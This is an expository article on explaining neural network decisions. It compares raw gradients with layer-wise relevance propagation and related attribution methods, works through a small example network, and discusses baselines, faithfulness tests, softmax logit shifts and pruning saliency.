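# Layer-wise relevance propagation and raw gradients as explanations of neural network decisions

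## What does it mean to attribute a decision to its inputs?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into one or more numbers, which its users interpret as a decision. An attribution assigns each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, a number that measures how much it contributed to a given output. Software usually displays an image's attribution as a heatmap over the picture and a text's attribution as highlighted words.

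The raw gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two long-established ways to attribute a deep network's output to its inputs. The raw gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed gradient maps for an image classifier and noted that earlier work on Bayesian classification had used a similar technique. LRP divides the output value itself among the inputs, working back from the output one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They considered derivatives unsuitable for this purpose because a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there.

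### Networks, scores and gradients

A neuron is the basic unit of computation in a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function g. In symbols, neuron j computes

z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j, and then x_j = g(z_j),

where x_i is the value arriving from neuron i, w_ij the weight on that connection and b_j the bias. The result x_j is the neuron's activation. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the group before, and a deep network stacks many layers between its input and its output.

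The score is the output number that an attribution explains. In a classifier, this is usually the logit of one class, which is its value before the final step, the softmax, converts all the class values into probabilities. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of the other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits when they generated images that a network would place firmly in one class. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) also choose the value just before the softmax as the function to explain.

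The gradient of the score is the list of its derivatives, one for each input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input, reusing each layer's results in the layer below. In training, it computes the derivative of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the weights, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce that error. For explanation, the weights stay fixed and backpropagation computes the derivative of the score with respect to the inputs. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel of an image, which is much of the method's appeal.

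### A small network

The following network has three inputs, two neurons in its middle layer and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 4·x3)

f = h1 + 0.5·h2

For the input x = (2, 0.5, 0), the forward pass (the ordinary computation from input to output) gives h1 = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(2 − 1 + 0) = 1, so the score is f = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The second input, x2, raises the score through h1 and lowers it through h2. The third input has the largest weight in the network, but its value here is zero.

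### Three senses of importance

Asking which of these inputs was important for the score of 3.5 is ambiguous, since the word covers three different questions.

One way to attribute a decision to its inputs is to ask how a small change in each input would affect the score. The gradient measures this, and in the example the score is most sensitive to x3, the input whose value is zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of attribution local and illustrate it with two investments, where capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An adviser who knows only this formula can recommend putting the next dollar into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have supplied $105,000 of the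 final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, so the multipliers that show where to invest next do not show which investment contributed more.

Another approach is to measure a feature's removal effect, which is the change in the score when a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature's absence, replaces it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran an early test of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. As Bau (2024) describes it in *Salience Maps*, they moved a small grey square across every position in an image and plotted the fall in the classifier's score. In most places the square made little difference. For one photograph that the network had labelled "Pomeranian", the label depended very strongly on the dog's face.

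In the small network, with zero as the baseline, removing x1 leaves h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the score falls from 3.5 to 1 and the removal effect is 2.5. Removing x2 leaves h1 = 2 and h2 = 2, so the score falls to 3 and the effect is 0.5. Removing x3 has an effect of 0 because x3 is already zero.

To divide the score into shares, Bach and colleagues look for one number per input such that the numbers add up, at least approximately, to the score. Positive shares represent evidence for the class, and negative shares represent evidence against it. The effects of removing inputs one at a time need not add up to the score. Those above add up to 3, while removing x1 and x2 together takes away the full 3.5. The missing 0.5 comes from an interaction, because x2 lowers h2 only while x1 keeps h2 above zero. If x1 is removed first, the successive losses are 2.5 for x1 and 1 for x2. If x2 is removed first,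 they are 0.5 for x2 and 3 for x1. Both pairs add up to 3.5, and the score alone is no reason to prefer either. The simplest form of LRP happens to assign shares of 3, 0.5 and 0.

Dividing a network's output among its inputs requires a convention, because the network alone does not determine the split. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the function returns the smaller of two inputs, x1 and x2. The baseline is zero for both, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients, the method the paper proposes, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. It assigns the whole output of 1 to x1. A rule from the economics of cost sharing assigns one half to each input, by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could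 be switched from baseline to actual value. The paper concedes that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Requiring the shares to add up to the score also doesn't rule out misleading ones, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. In a simple case of their construction, one input contributes +3 and another −1, for a score of 2. Splitting the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives shares of 1.5 and 0.5, which sum correctly but present the second input as counting for the class when it counted against it. The shares +3 and −1 also sum correctly, and they preserve the sign. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, and treat the choice of formula separately.

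### Why a removal effect depends on the baseline

Most networks expect a fixed number of inputs, so one cannot delete a pixel without putting another value in its place. Sundararajan and colleagues connect this to how people assign blame, since calling something a cause implies a comparison with a situation in which it was absent. For this comparison, they suggest a black image as the natural baseline in object recognition and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. They also recommend checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero.

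The table gives the removal effects in the small network for baselines of zero and one, showing how much they depend on this choice.

| Input replaced | Score, baseline 0 | Removal effect, baseline 0 | Score, baseline 1 | Removal effect, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| x3 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.5 | −2 |

With the second baseline, the effect of x2 changes sign and x3 goes from having no effect to having the largest. Both columns are correct, but the left shows the effect of a feature relative to a baseline of zero, and the right relative to a baseline of one. Whether zero or one better represents absence depends on what the inputs stand for, which the network's equations do not specify. A black baseline for photographs has the same limitation as zero does for x3, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, even if the network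 relies on the pixel being dark.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines several baselines for image classifiers and the assumption about missing features implicit in each. Bau raises the same difficulty for the grey square, since one could equally well blur a region or cover a circle. Ancona and colleagues also covered one photograph with grey patches of various sizes, and the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. These choices affect many explanation methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and colleagues, 2020) describes 26 methods as ways of simulating the removal of features, and identifies how features are removed as one of three choices that distinguish them.

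The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may then drop because the picture is unnatural, regardless of how important the missing pixels are. The raw gradient avoids these problems because it needs no baseline, but without one it cannot describe the effect of a feature's absence. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* draws this distinction between attribution methods that report only whether changing a pixel would change the prediction and those that divide up the difference between the prediction for the image and that for a reference image.

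### Faithfulness

An attribution can look convincing and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. A heatmap that highlights the dog in an image classified as "dog" is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

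Nobody can observe a network's "reasoning process" in a form that can be compared directly with a heatmap, so researchers test faithfulness by checking how well an attribution agrees with the network's behaviour when the attributed parts change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, finds many formal definitions of faithfulness for attributions, which broadly measure how the output changes when one perturbs the features marked as important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution to predict the observed effects of a specified family of interventions within a set tolerance. To address the problem of unnatural inputs, it also requires that the model's training covered such interventions. If the test masks words, for example, the training should have included masked text.

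Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a single counterexample is little evidence that a method is useless for a given task.

Even a graded measure of faithfulness requires a choice of test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three established criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the features selected by an explanation are deleted, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only those features are kept, and a smaller fall is better. Infidelity is the mean squared error when the attributions are used as multipliers to predict how random perturbations of the input change the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that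 any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict when inputs are redundant. If two words in a review are each enough to produce a "positive" verdict, an explanation that selects only one of them does perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone maintains the score, but fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting it changes nothing.

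How gradients and relevance compare on infidelity depends on the size of the perturbations. When the perturbations are tiny, the raw gradient does well almost by definition, because a derivative is the best linear prediction of a small change. It isn't guaranteed to do well when the perturbations set whole features to zero.

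## What does a raw gradient measure, and what does it miss?

For input i, the raw gradient is the limit

∂f/∂x_i = lim(ε→0) [f(x + ε·e_i) − f(x)] / ε,

where e_i stands for a step of one unit in input i alone. In the small network, both middle-layer neurons are active at x = (2, 0.5, 0), so each ReLU passes its total through unchanged and the chain rule gives

∂f/∂x1 = 1 + 0.5·1 = 1.5

∂f/∂x2 = 2 + 0.5·(−2) = 1

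∂f/∂x3 = 0.5·4 = 2

The largest derivative is for x3, and it is correct, since raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 3.5 to 3.7. But removing x3 by setting it to a baseline of zero does not change the score, because x3 is already 0. In their university lecture slides, *Propagation-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) describe the gradient as a measure of sensitivity that need not be related to the effect of removing a feature.

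The derivative can still predict some large changes. A ReLU network's score is linear in its inputs as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the prediction is exact under that condition. Setting x2 to zero leaves both neurons on, and the score falls by 0.5, as the derivative of 1 predicts. Setting x1 to zero switches h2 off once x1 drops below 1, so the score falls by 2.5 instead of the predicted 3.

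### Turning derivatives into a heatmap

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap needs a single number for each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three. Montavon and colleagues describe another common version, which squares the derivatives.

Both versions discard the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the signed gradient gives the direction in which to change a pixel's colour, but does not directly indicate whether the region counts for or against the prediction. For example, an input with a weight of 2 and a value of −1 has a positive derivative but lowers the score by 2.

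Montavon and colleagues note that the squared partial derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. A squared-gradient map therefore shows how much each input contributes to that steepness. In the small network, the squares add up to 2.25 + 1 + 4 = 7.25, which is unrelated to the score of 3.5.

### More like a car, or a car

Several of LRP's developers expanded this objection into a contrast between two questions. In an example from Samek, Binder and colleagues, partial derivatives show what change would make an image belong more or less to the category "car", while the explanation they want shows what in the image is evidence that a car is present. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) draws the same contrast with a scooter and adds zero as a reference point, so the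 explanation must show what made the function reach its value instead of zero.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels could uncover more of the bird and probably raise the score, so they expect a sensitivity map to mark the flowers, even though yellow flowers are no evidence of a rooster. In their LRP heatmap, the relevance lies on the comb and wattle. The example clearly shows the difference between asking which pixels would raise the score if changed and asking which pixels are evidence of a rooster. It is weaker as a prediction about gradient maps, because uncovering a rooster takes large, coordinated changes to many pixels, and a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes.

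The 2015 paper also gives a mechanical reason for the difference. When backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it multiplies the signal by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. A slight change in the image can turn the neuron on or off, which makes the backward signal jump. According to the paper, the gradient should therefore pick out mostly local details that make a particular car look more or less like a car, and few of the features that together make up the car.

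### The gap in a linear model

The two investments already showed this difference in a case without ReLUs. In any linear model,

f(x) = Σ_i w_i·x_i + b,

the derivative with respect to input i is w_i, whatever the input, while the amount that the input adds to this particular score is w_i·x_i.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate their maps with a linear model, where they regard it as easy to see that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. This is reasonable for asking which pixels the model responds to in general, if all pixels vary over a similar range. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that, for a single prediction, practitioners regularly inspect the products of weights and feature values instead. In the small network, the corresponding products of derivative and value are 3, 0.5 and 0, which moves x3 from first place to last. In Montavon and colleagues' interpretation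 of such a product, a feature is relevant only if it is present in the data and the model reacts positively to it.

Changing a feature's unit from metres to kilometres divides its value by a thousand, so its weight w_i must grow a thousandfold to keep the predictions the same. The product w_i·x_i does not change, but a ranking of features by gradient could change completely.

Gradient times input has its own weakness, which is that it depends on which input value is encoded as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs, as does a form of LRP that takes zero as its reference. In the linear model, a white pixel's product is w_i if white is encoded as 1 and zero if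 white is encoded as 0, and the bias absorbs the difference. Treating w_i·x_i as a contribution therefore assumes that zero means the feature is absent, just as measuring a removal effect requires choosing a baseline to represent absence.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient can also err in the opposite direction and give zero to an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one input,

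f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the derivative is 0. Relative to a baseline of x = 0, the input accounts for the whole score, but a small change to it has no effect because the function is saturated. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses this example to show that raw gradients violate a basic requirement: if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should receive a non-zero attribution.

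Saturation matters most when the evidence is redundant. For example, suppose f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and both inputs equal 1. Either input alone would bring the score to its maximum of 1, so both derivatives are zero, as if the network had responded to neither input. Removing one input at a time also leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, repairs this while still using only derivatives:

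IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

For the one-input function, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path consists of the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score. In the redundant example, each input receives an attribution of 0.5.

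These totals follow from the fact that integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness, so it does not single out the straight line. In the small network, the two orders of removing x1 and x2 correspond to two such paths, and the straight line happens to give the same shares as one of them, 3 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. They prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two inputs that have equal values and equal baselines and can be swapped without changing the function.

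Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, which according to the paper takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) caution in *Robust Explainability* that this may introduce an approximation error. With five evenly spaced points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the attribution in the saturated example is 0.8 instead of 1. Such errors are easy to detect because the attributions then fail to add up as completeness requires. The dependence on a baseline is a more lasting problem, since integrated gradients gives zero to any input that equals its baseline value.

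### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of images often look like scattered dots. Montavon and colleagues found this for a network trained on handwritten digits. Samek, Wiegand and Müller found it for a photograph of a volcano, where the map had large values in parts of the sky.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, identified a possible cause while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built ReLU networks with random weights, a single input, a single output and 200 neurons in each middle layer, then plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one middle layer, the derivative changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which one value doesn't help predict the next.

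They also proved how quickly the similarity between the gradients for two inputs falls with depth. Suppose that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Then only half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. This halves the correlation between the two gradients at each layer, so after L layers it is 1/2^L, which is less than one in a thousand for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With suitable normalisation, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L.

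This analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It gives a reason to expect noisy gradient maps in a deep network, but it doesn't establish how much of the noise in a trained classifier's maps comes from shattering.

SmoothGrad deals with the noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the mean:

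SG_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f(x + ε_k)/∂x_i, with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ².

Covert and Lee give 50 as a typical number of samples and note that users must tune σ, which determines how far from the actual input the method samples. In the saturated example at x = 2, the slope is 1 only where the noise carries the input below 1. With σ = 0.5 this happens about 2% of the time, so the attribution is about 0.02. With σ = 1 it is about 0.16. Neither is close to 1, and the method provides no way to identify a correct σ. The result also depends on whether one averages signed derivatives or absolute values, because positive and negative slopes cancel only when the derivatives are signed.

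SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the noise is small enough to keep both neurons of the small network active, the averaged gradients are still 1.5, 1 and 2, and x3 still ranks first.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem with the score itself. The softmax converts the logits f_1, …, f_C into probabilities by

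p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. But the gradient of logit f_i changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, two classifiers that make identical predictions on every input can have completely different gradient maps for the same logit.

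In the small network, for example, f can be treated as the logit of class A, alongside a class B whose logit is always zero. The network then gives class A a probability of about 97%. Subtracting 1.5·x1 from both logits leaves this probability unchanged, but the gradient of A's logit changes from (1.5, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 2), so the network appears to have stopped responding to x1.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a change to VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer to locate an object. Its heatmaps moved to the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the classifier's predictions stayed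 the same. Because the added connection has no effect on the loss, further training would not undo the change, and Lerma and Lucas consider it conceivable that something similar could arise by accident.

The problem also affects relevance computed from a single logit. Lerma and Lucas state that many of their considerations extend easily to LRP, although their demonstrations use only Grad-CAM. They should extend because LRP conserves relevance, which means it divides up the whole logit, including g(x) if that is part of it. In the example, A's logit falls from 3.5 to 0.5, and the shares in the simplest form of LRP change from 3, 0.5 and 0 to 0, 0.5 and 0. This also undermines the question of why the score reached its value and not zero. A logit of zero has no special meaning under the softmax, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

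One solution is therefore to explain such a difference. The added function cancels in f_A − f_B, which equals log(p_A/p_B) and so depends only on the predicted probabilities. In the example, the gradient of this difference is (1.5, 1, 2) both before and after the change. The same solution works for relevance if one treats the difference as a single output neuron whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. The added connection then has a weight of zero. The explanation now compares two classes, so the user has to choose which class to compare with.

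Lerma and Lucas recommend using the probabilities instead, a choice they defend at more length in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The gradient of a log probability is

∇log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j·∇f_j,

which compares the logit's gradient with an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Here too g cancels. But when the network is almost certain of class i, that average is almost equal to ∇f_i and the result is close to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate what remains. A difference between two logits does not shrink in this way.

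The argument establishes what is possible, but not why the gradients of ordinary classifiers look so orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that these gradients partly reflect what typical images of a class look like, which is different from what separates one class from another. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer residual network on small photographs in 100 classes, pushing the gradients towards or away from the structure of the data. They then used each version's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the version closest to the data identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. If another network's gradients explain a classifier better than its own, the orderliness of a gradient map is poor evidence that the map describes how the classifier decides.

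### Where the gradient is the right tool

Most of these objections apply to using the gradient to answer questions about contribution or removal. The gradient is exact as a derivative wherever the function has one, and a ReLU network lacks a derivative only at points where a neuron switches on or off. Computing the gradient also doesn't require choosing a propagation rule, as LRP does, a requirement Covert and Lee list among LRP's drawbacks.

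The gradient also depends only on the function being explained. Two networks that give the same scores on every input have the same gradients, even if their layers differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP lacks this property. But functions that are only nearly equal can have very different gradients because, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, a tiny, rapid ripple can change a function's slope drastically while barely changing its values. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

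Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, argues that derivatives can be read like the coefficients of a linear regression. A coefficient is the amount the prediction rises when a variable increases by one unit, and the derivative extends this reading to any differentiable model without requiring anyone to inspect its parameters. He trained a network with two hidden layers to classify film reviews from the words they contained, and averaged its derivatives over the test reviews. "Excellent" had the highest average and "worst" the lowest. Adding up the averages for the words present in a review gave the same classification as the network in 24,907 of 25,000 cases. The network was evidently close to linear on this task, which is the most favourable case for a gradient. Each input was 1 if the word was present and 0 if it was absent, so the sum in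 effect multiplied each average derivative by the input's value.

Raw gradients are also limited for words, because a feature that is either present or absent cannot change slightly. For continuous inputs, the gradient measures the effect of small adjustments, so it can show, for example, which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. In the small network, a slight change to x3 would raise the score the most, but someone going by the shares of 3, 0.5 and 0 would change x1.

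## Can a large gradient show what to adjust rather than what mattered?

Training a network consists of many small adjustments to its weights. At each step, the training procedure changes every weight w by

Δw = −η·∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Backpropagation supplies the derivative because training needs to know which adjustments would change the loss most. This suggests an argument against reading gradients as explanations. A large gradient marks leverage, meaning that a small adjustment there would have a large effect. The weight's present value may have done much or little to produce the output, and the gradient does not measure that.

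A weight of zero passes no signal on, so it contributes nothing to the output, but its gradient can still be the largest in the network. Training depends on this, because if each adjustment were proportional to the weight's contribution, a weight of zero would never change.

The argument is against a reading that does appear in print, in Ali Abdalla's 2021 article *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* for the online magazine The Gradient. The article describes the training gradient as essentially showing which weights are most important for the loss, and the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels as showing which pixels are most important in classifying the image. These gradients are of different functions and with respect to different variables, so an objection to the first description may not apply to the second.

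*Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022), a paper by users of LRP, draws a similar contrast for inputs. It describes LRP heatmaps as showing the features relevant to a decision, whereas sensitivity analysis shows which changes in features affect the network most. The car example from LRP's developers also concerns inputs. Neither that example nor Bach and colleagues' original objection to derivatives depends on how training works, so the argument from training is separate.

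### Weight gradients and input gradients

Consider one neuron's total, z = Σ_i w_i·x_i, and let δ be the derivative of the output with respect to z. The chain rule then gives

gradient of the weight w_i = δ·x_i

gradient of the input x_i = δ·w_i

while the amount that the connection adds to z is w_i·x_i. Each gradient contains one factor of this contribution and lacks the other. A weight's gradient depends on the size of the input but not directly on the size of the weight, and an input's gradient has the opposite gap. Teaching slides from Stanford CS231n, a course on deep learning for computer vision, derive the same pattern for whole layers. In slides for a University of Maryland course, Lin (2021) lists it among the unintuitive effects of backpropagation: when a large number multiplies a tiny one, the tiny one receives the large gradient.

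The table applies this to the first layer of the small network, where x = (2, 0.5, 0) and the score is 3.5. The value of δ is 1 for h1 and 0.5 for h2.

| Connection | Weight | Gradient of the weight | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 to h1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| x3 to h2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The third input has the largest gradient of the three, at 2. Its only weight ranks last among the weights, with a gradient of zero, because adjusting a weight has no effect while the input it multiplies is zero.

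Multiplying each gradient by its missing factor removes the disagreement, since (δ·x_i)·w_i and (δ·w_i)·x_i are equal. The last column sums to the score of 3.5, and its entries for each input sum to 3, 0.5 and 0, the same as gradient times input.

### Loss gradients and score gradients

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives to the correct class c. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is

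∂L/∂f_c = p_c − 1,

which is −0.5 when p_c = 0.5 and −0.01 when p_c = 0.99. For every other class j the derivative is p_j, and these add up to 1 − p_c. A backward pass from the loss therefore starts with a signal that fades as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. A backward pass from the score starts with 1, however confident the network is.

For a single input, using the gradient of the loss instead of the score can make little difference. In the earlier two-class version of the small network, the probability of class A is about 0.97. When A is the correct class, the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by −0.03, so (1.5, 1, 2) becomes about (−0.04, −0.03, −0.06). The sign reverses because a higher score means a lower loss, but the ranking by size stays the same. With more classes, the loss gradient also depends on the gradients of the other logits, which can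 change the ranking.

The fading of the loss gradient matters more when someone compares gradients across examples or averages them. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 99 images and 0.01 on one. If the gradients of the difference between the two logits are of similar size for all the images, the 99 correct predictions have a combined weight of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the single mistake has the same weight. An average of loss gradients therefore depends heavily on what the network still gets wrong. The loss also requires a correct label, which is often unavailable for the decision being explained, and when the network is wrong, the loss concerns the correct class instead of the one the network chose.

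Descriptions of explanation methods sometimes run the two gradients together. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) refers to gradient-based methods as using sensitivity information from gradients of the loss, and names Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among the prominent examples in its survey of methods. Both of these normally differentiate a class's output. The confusion is understandable, because training and explanation share most of the computation. Lo, Cohen and Ding (2015), in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the training gradient as a product of three factors,

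∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂o · ∂o/∂w,

where y is the network's output and o is the activation of the neuron that the weight w feeds. They use the middle factor for explanation and observe that training already involves it. That a gradient plays a part in training is therefore no objection in itself. The first factor brings in the error and the last brings in the adjustment of a weight, and the middle factor depends on neither.

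### A product of three weights

Suppose a signal of 1 passes through three connections in a row, each of which multiplies it by a weight, so the output is g = w1·w2·w3. With weights of 4, 1 and 0.25, the output is 1. The derivative for each weight is the product of the other two:

∂g/∂w1 = 1 · 0.25 = 0.25

∂g/∂w2 = 4 · 0.25 = 1

∂g/∂w3 = 4 · 1 = 4

In general ∂g/∂w_i = g/w_i, so the smallest weight always has the largest gradient. Anyone who assumes that credit should be proportional to a weight's size will conclude that the gradient gives the worst possible answer.

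But proportional credit does not fit the chain's behaviour. Setting any one of the three weights to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. Weight times gradient gives the same drop of 1 for each weight. It is exact even for complete removal because g is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed.

Crediting weights by size would also give different answers for chains that do the same thing. Dividing w1 by 4 and multiplying w3 by 4 turns the weights into (1, 1, 1). The chain still multiplies its signal by 1, but the credits would change from very unequal to equal. In a ReLU network, one can likewise multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing any output. The rescaled weights and their gradients change, but each weight times its gradient stays the same.

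The three values add up to 3, although the output is only 1, because each weight in the chain forms its own layer. In a ReLU network without biases, the products of weight and gradient add up to the score within each layer. In the small network, the first-layer values add up to 3.5, as do the output-layer values, 3 and 0.5.

The intuition in favour of the large weight is partly right under a different baseline. A weight of 1 passes the signal on unchanged, so 1 is a reasonable baseline for a multiplier. Replacing w1 with 1 lowers the output to 0.25, replacing w2 changes nothing, and replacing w3 raises the output to 4. Relative to this baseline, the first weight amplified the signal and the third suppressed it. Credit still isn't proportional to size, since the third weight would need a negative share. The example is a sound objection to using raw gradients of weights as measures of contribution,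 but not to multiplying those gradients by the weights.

### Needed weights with a gradient of zero

Pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights, requires a measure of how much the network depends on each one. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defines the saliency of a weight as the change in training loss from setting the weight to zero and keeping it there. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show gradients instead of this effect of removal.

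Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss again would have been far too laborious, so Le Cun and colleagues estimated the effect with a Taylor series, which predicts a change in a function from its derivatives at one point. If each weight w_k changes by Δw_k, their approximation is

ΔL ≈ Σ_k g_k·Δw_k + ½·Σ_k h_kk·Δw_k²,

where g_k is the gradient of the loss and h_kk is its second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. The approximation leaves out interactions between weights and all higher-order terms.

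Once training has reached a minimum of the loss, every g_k is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The first sum's term is therefore zero for every weight, including those the network needs. Deleting a weight makes Δw_k = −w_k, so the second sum gives it a saliency of ½·h_kk·w_k².

If the loss were L = (w − 3)², for example, training would end at w = 3, where the gradient is zero. The second derivative is 2, so the estimated increase in loss from deleting the weight is ½·2·3² = 9, which equals the loss at w = 0. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, which worked for the product, gives 0 × 3 = 0.

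Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting the parameters with the lowest estimated saliency first raised the loss significantly less than deleting those with the smallest magnitude first, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the neglected interactions and higher-order terms began to matter. With retraining, the network performed almost as well after losing about 1,500 parameters.

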